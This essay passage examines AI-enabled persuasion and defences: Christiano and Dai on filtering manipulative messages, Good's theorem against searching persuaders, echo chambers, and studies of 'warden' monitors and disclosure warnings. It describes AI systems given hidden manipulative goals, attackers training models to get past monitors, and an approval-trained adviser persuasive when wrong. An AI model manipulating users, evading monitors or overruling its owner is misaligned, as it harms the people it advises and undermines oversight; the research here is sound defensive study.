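A community that shuts out manipulators also shuts out people who could teach it something. Paul Christiano tried to solve this problem in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want and what is true, alone and with others, and "competition" to mean making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. Competition pushes people towards the ideas that spread best, which may not be the ones they would choose on reflection.

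Christiano proposes handing the competition over to AI systems that people can trust. The AIs would earn money for their owners and keep them safe, while the owners took as much time as they needed to think. If this worked, nobody would have to adopt a belief because it helped them win.

Conversation does not fit the plan because it is part of both activities. Suppose Alice and Bob want to settle a disagreement. They need to talk because each has experience the other lacks, and because judging a view includes hearing a good case for it from someone who takes it seriously. Christiano adds that contact with other people helps us stay sane. But while Alice and Bob talk, each can leave things out selectively, mislead the other or exploit the other's fears. Each also has a motive to become smarter faster than the other, even if both would prefer to take their time.

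They could separate and think things through on their own, perhaps for a very long time. They might keep trading, but they could not really learn from each other. Coming back together might also be hard, because either of them could have decided in the meantime to treat the other as an opponent. Christiano suggests that they might share details of their histories to rebuild trust, but he calls such remedies exotic and has no clean solution. A reader of his essay thought the likely result was small groups whose members trust each other and can still think well, but who cannot pass on what they learn. If one group discovered a serious flaw in everyone else's moral views, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a trick.

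Isolation would also remove a pressure that corrects some mistakes. Christiano imagines a community that reasons so badly that it gets factual questions wrong and reaches insane conclusions about how to use its resources. At present, people with more accurate beliefs would outcompete it, and it would have to change or lose influence. If its wealth were secure and AI ran its affairs, it could stay wrong indefinitely, and everyone else could only wait for it to correct itself. Christiano still favours separating deliberation from competition but finds this prospect frightening.

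In the replies, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, is more pessimistic. Dai argues that the habits of reasoning people now rely on came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest or because other societies adopted them to keep up. Without that pressure, these habits might drift as clothing fashions do, because people use both beliefs and clothes to signal things about themselves. Dai thinks bad deliberation will probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

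Christiano's guess is lower. He thinks 10 per cent of the future's value will be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. Competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second, so on his numbers it would save about 5 per cent. On Dai's view it could save far more.

Neither Christiano nor Dai has much evidence. Christiano sees little sign in history that societies become permanently worse at reasoning, and he notes that violence and insecure property, both of which his plan would remove, played an essential part in many declines. Dai points to decline in the present, including friends who kept believing that the 2020 American election was stolen whatever arguments they heard, but that is an anecdote about a few years. No society has ever been rich, safe and free of competition, so we cannot tell from history how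 such a society would reason.

One of Christiano's largest concerns is that AI could let people lock in a belief. He leans towards "paternalistic" restrictions on some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. Such a restriction might let the pastor's congregation use its filters but stop it from ordering an AI to keep them forever. This seems a sensible compromise, because it limits only the power to bind people who have not yet thought about the matter, including the members' future selves.

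### Whether an enclave could stay sealed

Several readers of Shlegeris's essay doubted that communities could shut out the truth for long. One accepted that companies would sell chatbots that don't challenge their customers' faith, but thought nobody would sell one that prevented its users from ever talking to an honest chatbot. This reader expected most people to meet an honest one eventually, through curiosity or by accident. If it cared about their welfare and thought they were in a bad situation, it would persuade them to keep in touch until they had talked everything through.

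Shlegeris replied that he sees no structural difference between an honest chatbot and a dishonest one trying to take everything you own. Both are strangers with an interest in changing your mind. A family could reasonably have its own AI monitor any conversation with an outside chatbot, and that AI could cut off the honest chatbot too.

However, the objection gets stronger over longer periods. If people lived forever and only 1 per cent of a community's members left each year, about six in every 100,000 would remain after 975 years (0.99⁹⁷⁵ = 0.000055). To last until the year 3000 without new members, an enclave would need a shield with almost no gaps.

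But a community that loses many members can survive if it has enough children. Opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) cite research on the Old Order Amish, who live apart from modern society for religious reasons. One Pennsylvania church lost 30 per cent of its members, and other researchers reported losses of up to 50 per cent. Yet an expert on the Amish testified that their U.S. population had gradually grown over the previous 50 years. The honest-chatbot objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that enclaves would be perfectly sealed, but less reason to doubt that they would last.

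Another reader thought that AI companies' published rules would prevent all this, since models are supposed to be objective under those rules. A third disagreed because OpenAI's rules let whoever builds a product on a model give it instructions that override its users', so a community's leaders could probably stop its AI tutor from discussing certain subjects. This reader still expected companies and governments to find rules that avoided the worst results, if AI systems followed rules reliably.

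Shlegeris agreed that this could happen but called it illiberal for AI companies to decide how people must reflect and what they must be exposed to. He also doubted that it would happen without a ban, because companies can compete to offer the most agreeable model. A ban would be hard to enforce because it would have to cover models that anyone can download and alter. He also argued that his scenario only extends what the United States already permits, since parents there may homeschool their children. He is right about current law, but homeschooling has not so far divided the country into unreachable communities. His scenario requires AI to make isolation far more effective than it has been, which remains a forecast.

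### The right to withdraw and the children who did not choose it

The case for letting adults withdraw is strong. Someone who refuses to listen to a salesman wrongs nobody, and if outside influence becomes as dangerous as Shlegeris expects, avoiding it is self-defence. A government that could force people to hear outside views would also get to choose those views, an alarming power if it has persuasive AI of its own. Separate communities can also benefit everyone else, because a mistake that spreads through the rest of society may not reach them.

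American law already protects some families who withdraw from wider society. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and a county court fined three Amish and Mennonite parents $5 each for keeping their 14- and 15-year-olds at home after the eighth grade. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the parents. It accepted that high school would expose the children to competitive, worldly values at the age when they had to learn the Amish way of life. It also found that Wisconsin had not shown that one or two more years of school mattered enough to override the parents' religious freedom. The Court wrote that a philosophical rejection of modern society, like Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not have qualified for the same protection.

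The Court widened this protection in June 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025) explains. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, parents in Maryland objected to storybooks with gay and transgender characters that public schools were using with young children. The Court ruled six to three that the schools had to let these children miss the lessons while the case continued. The parents only had to show that the lessons posed "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they wanted to pass on, not that the school was making anyone break a religious rule. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that mere exposure to an idea does not force anyone to give up their religion, and that the ruling sets no meaningful limit on which lessons parents can refuse.

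Both cases restrict what public authorities can require. Neither gives parents a right to an AI that hides evidence from children, but the second makes it harder for schools to present views that a family wants to keep from its children.

The argument is different for a child raised in an enclave. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) discusses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of "rights-in-trust", freedoms that children cannot use yet but that adults must preserve for them. For example, cutting off a baby's legs violates its right to walk later, even though it cannot walk now. An upbringing that left someone unable to consider any other way of life might similarly take away a choice before they were old enough to make it.

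Feinberg's idea is more convincing as a minimum than as a call to maximize options. Children should be able to find out that other ways of life exist and to leave for one of them. The idea cannot simply mean that every child should have as many options as possible, because growing up Amish opens a way of life that is hardly available to a child from a Milwaukee suburb, and neither childhood includes all the options of the other.

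Two justices in the Amish case were concerned about this minimum. Justice White voted for the parents but thought the question was close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and that the state could legitimately prepare them for a life other than the one they knew. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, thought the courts should have asked the children for their views. Fifteen-year-old Frieda Yoder had testified that high school was against her own religious views, but the courts had not heard from the other two children.

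The decision was easier to accept because the Amish were not completely isolated. The three children had finished the eighth grade at public school. Their community taught them enough to deal with outsiders when necessary, and young people chose whether to be baptised only in late adolescence. An AI tutor that taught a child from the age of four and a monitor that read every message could together remove nearly all of this contact and make the choice about baptism a formality. One can agree with the decision and still think that no parent has a right to build an enclave that closed.

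A reasonable rule would let adults withdraw as far as they like but guarantee their children some contact with people who believe other things, including conversations that the community does not monitor. A teacher from outside, a public library or an aunt who left the church could provide this contact without an open internet connection, which may be as dangerous as the parents fear.

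## When it is reasonable to refuse to listen

An adult may have every right to stop listening to outsiders and still be making a mistake, because hearing an argument takes little effort and the listener can always reject it. A theorem in decision theory supports this reasoning, but it holds only under conditions that a skilled persuader can violate.

### Why free evidence should never hurt

The British statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931. Good showed that a rational person choosing between several actions should expect to do at least as well by making a free observation first as by choosing at once, and better if the observation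 might change the choice.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an investment gains $100 if some claim about a company is true and loses $200 if it is false. Someone who thinks either is equally likely would lose $50 on average by investing, so they keep their money. Now they get to hear one argument for the claim, picked at random. Such an argument sounds convincing with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, hearing a convincing one should raise their belief from 0.50 to

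(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83

At that probability, investing is worth $50 on average. They will hear a convincing argument 30 per cent of the time and otherwise keep their money, so listening is worth 0.30 × $50 = $15.

The general proof is that someone who observes first can pick the best action for each possible result, while someone who chooses at once has to take the same action whatever the result would have been. The first person could always ignore what they learned and take that same action, so on average they cannot do worse. They can still be unlucky, because in the example a convincing argument for a false claim turns up 5 per cent of the time.

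Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out what the theorem assumes:

- The observation costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities.
- Making it does not affect the events on which the success of the action depends.
- The person revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected value.
- They know in advance that they will do this.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. Someone who glances at it can read the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, they can't rule out 52 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar on an even number looks good, but it loses because 53 is odd. When the number is even, the bet on odd looks good and loses for the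 same reason, so someone who looks first is led to the losing bet every time.

Philosophers dispute this case because it assumes that people cannot tell exactly what the glance has taught them. Listeners often have a similar problem with arguments, because they know what the speaker said but not how the speaker chose it.

### What happens when the speaker can search

Suppose the speaker wants the investment to go ahead and can look through 50 arguments before presenting one. Even if the claim is false, the probability of finding at least one convincing argument is

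1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995

If a claim is true, a persuader will almost certainly find a convincing argument for it. But the listener would hear a convincing argument even if the claim were false, so hearing one should hardly change their mind.

| What the speaker does | Convincing argument if the claim is true | Convincing argument if it is false | Belief should rise from 0.50 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers one argument at random | 50% | 10% | 0.83 |
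| Searches 50 arguments | almost 100% | 99.5% | 0.501 |
| Equally likely to do either | 75% | 54.7% | 0.58 |

A listener who treats the searching speaker as an honest one will give the claim a probability of 0.83 and invest nearly every time, losing just under $50 on average. They would have done better to refuse the conversation. They make the same mistake as the judge who took the prosecutor's investigation for a perfect test, because they apply Bayes' rule to the argument but ignore how the speaker found it. Ahmed and Salow cite a 1989 result by the economist John Geanakoplos that taking a signal at face value is one way Good's theorem can fail.

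Fifty arguments is a modest number for an AI. In this example, even a speaker with 12 to choose from, the minimum for the persuasion-trained chatbots described earlier, would find a convincing one for 72 per cent of false claims.

A persuader can break the other assumptions too. A long conversation takes time, so it isn't free. Listening can also change what happens next, because a con artist may try harder with someone who answers. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that information can leave people worse off when others react to them having it.

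A listener who knows about the search can protect themselves by ignoring the argument, but people usually don't know which kind of speaker they face. If half of speakers are honest, a convincing argument should raise the listener's belief only to 0.58. The investment is worth making only if that belief is above two-thirds, so the listener should turn it down. When the speaker happens to be honest, the listener then loses the $15 that the argument was worth. A convincing argument would justify investing only if more than three-quarters of speakers were honest.

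Skilled persuasion can do harm without changing anyone's mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that people may respond to AI persuasion by becoming more stubborn and more sceptical of every argument. This would undermine AI help with reasoning that would otherwise be very useful.

### The case for not following arguments

The blogger Scott Alexander defends this kind of stubbornness in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and after that the rebuttals of the rebuttals.

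He escaped this by reading other cranks. Each made an argument he could not refute, but the arguments contradicted one another. Noah's Flood cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Some of the arguments that had convinced him therefore had to be wrong, and he concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and won't change his mind, however good an argument sounds.

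Alexander points out that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence either way, so Bayes' rule recommends ignoring it. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. But he thinks that people with little education are right to refuse any belief that sounds weird, because politicians, crooked businessmen and charming lovers could otherwise argue them into anything.

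How much a listener should discount a convincing argument depends on the listener's skill and on how many arguments the speaker has searched through. Suppose only one false argument in 1,000 would fool an expert, instead of one in ten. A speaker who searches 50 arguments for a false claim will find one that fools the expert about 5 per cent of the time, so a convincing argument should still raise the expert's belief to 0.95. A speaker who searches 5,000 will succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, so a convincing argument should barely change the expert's belief. If an AI could search this widely, even experts would have reason to ignore persuasive strangers in their own field.

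Alexander admits that the policy has a serious drawback. He thinks that people who always follow arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He also notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say astrology doesn't work. Someone who stops judging arguments has to keep the beliefs they started with or defer to an authority, so they will do only as well as those beliefs or that authority. Archaeologists are a good authority to defer to because they can check one another's work, but the people who raised you may not be.

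### How the same reasoning excuses ignoring everything

Another argument for refusing to listen starts from being right. The philosopher Saul Kripke first presented it in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman discussed it in print the following year. In the version that *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* quotes from Harman, the reasoning goes like this:

1. I know that something is true.
2. Any evidence against it is therefore evidence against a truth, so I know that it is misleading.
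3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. So I should disregard all future evidence against what I know.

The conclusion would let people ignore nearly everything that conflicts with their opinions, even though each step toward it looks harmless. A congregation and a group of historians could each use it to ignore the other.

Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Someone who meets strong evidence against a belief no longer knows that it is true, so they no longer know that the evidence is misleading. This explains why they shouldn't ignore the evidence once they have it, but not why they shouldn't take precautions while they still know the belief is true. They might avoid everyone who disagrees, take a pill that fixes the belief in place, or use an AI filter, which could have the same effect as the pill.

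*Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow, 2024) tries to close this gap. Suppose a football fan reads in a reliable newspaper that Arsenal won, and believes it. The fan might avoid a second reliable newspaper in case it reports a defeat. But someone who really believes that Arsenal won should expect the second newspaper to report a win too, and so has no reason to avoid it. On this view, dogmatists are not confident enough in their own beliefs.

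In other cases, people can hold a belief and still think they might meet strong evidence against it. Someone picks up a suitcase, judges it to weigh about 15 kilograms and believes it weighs less than 18. They could check whether it weighs more than 17.5. A dogmatist would say that checking can only lead them to give up a true belief. Salow replies that they should consider what would be true if the check made a difference. If the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kilograms, it may well weigh more than 18, so they have no reason to protect the belief.

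Salow assumes that people will respond rationally to the evidence they meet, and notes that when they won't, avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic. This exception applies to Alexander, who refuses to listen because he can't judge the arguments, whereas the dogmatist refuses because he already knows the answer.

People can easily mistake the second reason for the first, but they can check whether they also discount arguments for their own view. Someone who can't judge arguments about ancient history should be equally unmoved by clever arguments on their own side, and less sure of anything such arguments led them to believe. The filters in Shlegeris's enclaves would fail this check because they block only arguments against the community's beliefs.

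### Missing voices and distrusted ones

People who have heard only one side of a question may need very different help depending on whether they are in an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber, a distinction Nguyen draws in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident, as when someone gets all their news from friends who share their politics. An echo chamber is a community whose members distrust outsiders and whose shared beliefs include reasons for that distrust.

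In the investment example, a person in a bubble who hears a convincing argument has no reason to suspect the speaker, so their belief rises from 0.50 to 0.83. A member of an echo chamber who believes that all outsiders search for whatever will mislead people hears the same argument, and their belief rises only to 0.501. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly. More arguments from outside would help the first person but not the second, who has a reason to discount each one.

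Contact with outsiders can even strengthen an echo chamber. If a leader warns that outsiders will call the group a cult, and they do, the correct prediction makes the leader seem more trustworthy. Nguyen's real example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that a Washington pizza restaurant housed a child trafficking ring. One believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to police. Others on his online forum decided he was a paid actor.

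Nguyen relies partly on research showing that the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh kept their beliefs despite frequent contact with opposing views. The experiments in which an AI rebutted conspiracy theories give some reason for optimism, since many believers changed their minds. Perhaps most of them were not in echo chambers, or they distrusted journalists and officials but not a chatbot.

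Distrust of outsiders is sometimes reasonable. Nguyen points out that someone who opposed the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have been right to think most people around them were corrupt and untrustworthy. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022), however, argues that bubbles and echo chambers are always defective and that people in them should try to escape.

But people in an echo chamber may have no reason to think they are in one. Nguyen imagines a teenager who was raised in an echo chamber and energetically investigates new sources, but judges them by what trusted parents have taught. The teenager's diligence only strengthens their distrust of outside sources. Nguyen argues that to get out, such a person would have to suspend all their beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and give every source a fresh hearing.

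Derek Black, a neo-Nazi's child who became a teenage star of white nationalist radio, did something like this over several years. It began after Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned Black's trust.

This is one case, and giving every source a fresh hearing would be risky in a world full of skilled persuaders. It makes sense when most sources are honest, but it is also what a manipulator would ask for. A patient, friendly AI might earn someone's trust as Stevenson did and then misuse it.

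### What would make listening safe again

**Knowing how the speaker chose the arguments** would let a listener correct for the choice. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a clever salesman with a box that may contain a diamond. The salesman says only true things but chooses which ones to say, so the buyer should also consider what he could have said and didn't.

A weak argument counts against a conclusion if the speaker would have used a better one had they found it. Suppose that, in the investment example, some of the convincing arguments are nearly decisive: one argument in 20 if the claim is true, but only one in 1,000 if it is false. A speaker who searches 50 arguments will find a nearly decisive one 92 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. If the best argument the speaker offers is merely convincing, the listener's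 belief in the claim should fall from 0.50 to about 0.08. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the same point with a statistical model.

Selected evidence can be more useful than random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random measurement with the highest of several, for an evaluator who knows which kind they are seeing. The highest is more informative if the errors follow a bell curve, but less informative if large overestimates are common enough, as in an exponential distribution.

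Real people find such corrections difficult. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on this kind of model. The people judging the evidence departed from the theory's predictions, and those who could select the evidence always benefited. Yudkowsky notes that a buyer's confidence should rise while the salesman keeps finding new points and drop when he stops, because he has evidently run out. A chatbot can keep making points for as long as anyone asks, which removes this clue.

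**Delaying action** can help even a listener who knows nothing about how the speaker chose the arguments. Good's proof depends on being able to ignore what one learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers cautious people who judge each option by the worst of the probabilities they find plausible. By this standard, free information cannot make them worse off if they can set it aside, but it can if they have to act on it. An offer that expires tonight pressures a listener to act on what they have just heard.

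Waiting also weakens the persuasion, since more than half of the shift in opinion in the political experiments faded within a month. But the effect of sound arguments can fade too, so the delay is most useful if people spend it finding out more. The medical profession does this on a large scale. Alexander observes that responsible doctors ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated them and specialist organisations have reviewed them. A patient who needs a heart operation may not be able to wait that long, and waiting does little good if the same chatbot repeats its argument every evening.

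Hearing a rival of equal skill teaches the listener something only if the rival does more than argue the opposite. If each side can search 50 arguments, both will almost certainly find a convincing one, and the listener will end up where they started, protected from being misled but no better informed. This is roughly what happened to Alexander with Velikovsky.

A rival is more useful for finding faults that the listener can check. Suppose the rival exposes 80 per cent of the convincing arguments for false claims and wrongly discredits 10 per cent of those for true ones. If the searching speaker's argument survives, the listener's belief should rise to

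0.90 / (0.90 + 0.995 × 0.20) = 0.82

This is almost as high as belief should be after an honest speaker's argument. If the rival exposes only 20 per cent of the bad arguments, belief should rise to 0.53. The rival therefore needs to be about as skilled as the persuader, who will otherwise choose arguments whose faults the rival can't find. Since AI systems already out-argue champion debaters in text, the rival would often have to be another AI, and the listener would need some reason to trust it.

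## Whether a trusted AI filter offers a way out

People who cannot out-argue a skilled persuader could have an AI read their messages first. The filter would block, flag or explain manipulative ones, so its owner could stay in touch with strangers instead of retreating into an enclave. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI agents could act as an "epistemic backstop" of this kind. This works only if the AI can tell manipulation from honest argument. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about whether it could in 2021, in the comments on Christiano's story about how AI might go wrong.

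### Christiano's case for the filter

Christiano expects people in a world full of capable AI to ignore most messages from strangers because they will receive far too many. He also expects that attackers usually won't be able to force people to see information, much as they usually can't shoot people in the street today. He expects automated systems to have read most of the messages he does look at, and to tell him what effect each is meant to have.

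His central claim is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose an attacker generates a thousand messages and sends the one it predicts will work best. A defender of equal ability can make the same prediction when the message arrives. If the message is likely to change the mind of the defender's owner for a reason the owner would not endorse, the defender can block it or explain the problem.

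Deposits and legal liability would make up for a filter that misses most attacks. Suppose a stranger has to put down $50 to reach you, and loses it if the message turns out to be manipulative. If manipulating you is worth $2 on average and your filter catches one attempt in 20, the attacker loses an average of $2.50 per message (0.05 × $50), which is more than the manipulation is worth. An honest sender whom the filter wrongly penalises once in 1,000 messages loses an average of five cents per message. Someone still has to decide which messages were harmful. Christiano would base this on what the recipient would think on reflection, which is hard for a court to establish.

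He regards filtering as the smaller part of this plan and compares the whole problem to computer security. He does not think the problem looks especially hard in principle, but he thinks civilisation may still be unable to cope with it. The people who are easiest to manipulate would lose their influence over the future for a time.

### Correcting for a message

Christiano sketched a simple model of the defence. It has three quantities:

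- X is the judgement a person would reach through idealised deliberation.
- X′ is the judgement they actually reach.
- X″ is their AI's best estimate of X after it has seen X′. The AI acts on X″.

Suppose X′ is a person's support for some policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, and an attacker's message raises it by 12 points, to 62. If the AI detects the message and estimates its effect correctly, it subtracts the 12 points and acts on 50, so the attacker gains nothing. If the AI estimates that the message adds only 5 points, it acts on 57, and the attacker gains 7.

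The general argument uses the rule that limited the prosecutor, which is that a rational estimate cannot be expected to move in a predictable direction. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, then

average X″, as the attacker expects it = average X, as the attacker expects it

The message cannot change the right-hand side, because X is what the person would conclude without manipulation. It therefore cannot change the left-hand side either.

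This protects the AI's actions for its owner, but not the owner's beliefs. The person in the example still thinks 62, unless the AI withholds the message or persuades them that the message misled them. An attacker can also do damage without steering anyone, by making a message's effect unpredictable. If the message adds anywhere from 0 to 24 points, depending on the person's mood, subtracting 12 is right on average but may be wrong by as much as 12 in a given case, which makes the person's judgement a poorer guide for their AI.

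The model also fails, or becomes much harder to apply, in several situations:

- **The attacker knows more.** It may have private facts about the person, or a better model of how they react.
- **Nobody can define X.** No one has a precise description of idealised deliberation, so the AI has no agreed target to estimate.
- **The AI is supposed to obey.** An AI that hears 62 and acts on 50 is overruling its owner. Christiano wants people to stay in control of their AI systems, so an AI can't treat its owner's judgement merely as evidence.
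- **Other people's views matter.** What others think is also evidence about X, and the attacker may know things about them that the defender does not.

### Dai's objections

Dai asked about an attacker who tells an AI to keep talking to Christiano until he believes some ideology and starts spreading it to his friends. Each message would look like part of a normal conversation about right and wrong. Dai asked how a filter could tell this from a sincere discussion, and requested one sentence that the filter might say to its owner.

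Christiano answered that it depends on the attack. If a message would lead him to a false conclusion, the filter should explain the error. If it contains a threat, the filter should help him follow his own policy on threats. But Dai had in mind false claims in philosophy, where neither Christiano nor his AI could find the error. To find it, they would need to know which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth, and nobody does.

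Christiano then considered an attacker that thinks of several things a person might naturally say and always sends the one that most helps its cause. The defender can tell which side each message favours, but it never sees the messages the attacker discarded. A single message is little evidence of manipulation. But if honest messages favoured each side equally often, ten in a row would favour the attacker's side by chance only about once in 1,000 times (0.5¹⁰), so the defender would soon become suspicious.

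But someone with good reasons for a view keeps pushing in one direction, just as a manipulator does. Christiano thinks the defender will confuse the two only if the right answer depends on something that other people know but the defender and his AI do not. That is a large exception, because learning what others know is one of the main reasons people discuss hard questions.

Dai also guessed at how such a filter might work. It could learn what the real Wei Dai would say and flag anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had manipulated Dai. But Dai might also come to an unexpected moral view through honest thought, and Dai's own AI might then warn that mentioning it to Christiano would raise the risk of being blocked. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted people would say. People who tried to improve the filters would have the same problem, because a proposal to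 change a filter looks just like an attack on it.

Christiano wanted a filter that would judge a message by its effects instead of guessing whether the sender had been compromised, though he agreed that for moral arguments his proposal would look a lot like Dai's. He would rather put off hard moral questions until the dangerous period is over, and meanwhile tell his AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried more that people might not agree to wait, and might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AI systems not to protect them.

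Christiano has the better argument about scams, sales and threats, where the owner can usually recognise the harm afterwards and a court often could too. But Dai's objection seems to hold for moral and religious questions, which an enclave cares about most.

### An adviser that is sincere and wrong

A filter designed to detect attackers does not protect people from a well-meaning but mistaken adviser. Suppose a company wants its AI to become good at moral philosophy and trains it on professional philosophers' grades of its arguments. Like other training on approval, this rewards whatever the graders find convincing. The company could reward only mechanically checked proofs in mathematics, but ethics has no such check.

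A company could penalise an AI whenever it wins a grader's approval for a provably false claim. This training could only use questions with provable answers, so the company would have to hope that the AI also became less persuasive when it was wrong about other questions. No one has shown that it would. Telling the AI to be accurate would not help, because it would already rate its false claims as accurate. If billions of people relied on the same AI adviser, they might all adopt its mistake and then build institutions around it.

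### Filters that read a live conversation

Researchers have begun to test AI systems that watch a conversation and warn the user. In the most direct test, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions about hiring, file access, business strategy and investment after talking to an AI. In half of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. Some participants had a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and sent them private advice but could not block anything.

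*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that labelled an AI's manipulative tactics as it used them and explained the AI's possible aim. The 488 participants asked for advice on everyday matters from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that raised an alert when a chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand or did something similar. The study had 150 participants in five groups.

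| Defence | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | Decisions that matched the AI's hidden goal | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| DISARM | Movement towards the AI's view, out of 100 | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| AI Watchdog's simple alerts | Manipulative recommendations that people followed | 71.7% | 53.7% |

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest AI advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 percentage points. If losing good advice is as bad as falling for manipulation, a warden does more good than harm only when more than

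8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) = 20 per cent

of conversations are manipulative. For most people today the true share is probably lower. The calculation is a little harsh, since some of the lost "success" did no harm. For example, people often offered an honest coding assistant a single file instead of the whole folder it had asked for. But a filter that runs all day needs far fewer false alarms than one that people switch on for a suspicious salesman.

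A warden may not need to be as capable as the attacker. In simulated conversations, with language models playing the users, attackers succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time when there was no warden. A warden no more capable than the user cut this to 13.5 per cent, and one as capable as the attacker cut it to 10.8 per cent. This is more encouraging than Christiano's argument, which assumes equal ability. However, the attackers were ordinary models following instructions. A serious attacker would train its AI against the popular wardens until it learned to get past them.

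DISARM had the largest effect, but it also had an advantage that no real filter would have. The manipulative AI wrote down its tactic and aim before each reply, and the interface read that plan. DISARM therefore met the condition in Christiano's model that the defender knows what the attacker knows. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them hardly more than chance would predict. The wardens also worked from the conversation alone, but their task was probably easier, because noticing that an adviser keeps praising the worse fund is simpler than deciding whether a sentence exploits someone's guilt.

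People can resist manipulation without recognising it. In the *AI Watchdog* study, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, yet the simple alerts made them less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations. Alerts that also required a written response had no clear effect.

### Labels, warnings and training

Labelling messages as "AI-generated" is the simplest defence, but it does almost nothing to reduce persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a policy message written by GPT-4o. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points, with no significant difference between the groups.

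Telling people what an AI is trying to do helps much more than telling them that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot under three conditions. Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no label, by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, and by 6.3 points when the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. The plain label added little, since at least 98 per cent of those who saw no label knew they were talking to an AI anyway. But the fuller disclosure works only if the chatbot's operator reports its instructions honestly, which a manipulator would not do.

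A general warning avoids this problem because it does not need the persuader's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the chatbots' effect on political attitudes by 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no clear difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

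The experiments did not test whether a warning also halves the effect of good advice. There is some reason to hope it doesn't, because AI with strong evidence still talked people out of conspiracy theories despite a warning. Perhaps a warning makes people examine arguments more closely, and sound arguments hold up better under scrutiny. To settle the question, an experiment would need to give the same warning before true and false arguments.

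Training people in advance has a weaker record against chatbots. Psychologists call this inoculation because it exposes people to mild examples of manipulation so that they recognise the real thing. It is cheap to deliver, and *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second lessons as advertisements to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable content. They also cite five studies in which it helped people spot emotional manipulation, but helped them judge what was true only when researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

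In one experiment, briefing people on manipulative tactics before they talked to a chatbot did not clearly reduce how often they followed it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had more success with an exercise in which people played the part of a language model being trained. The exercise cut the odds that an AI would persuade them by 42 per cent, which would lower a 50 per cent chance of being persuaded to 37 per cent. The result was only just statistically significant.

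### Opposing AIs and AI fact-checkers

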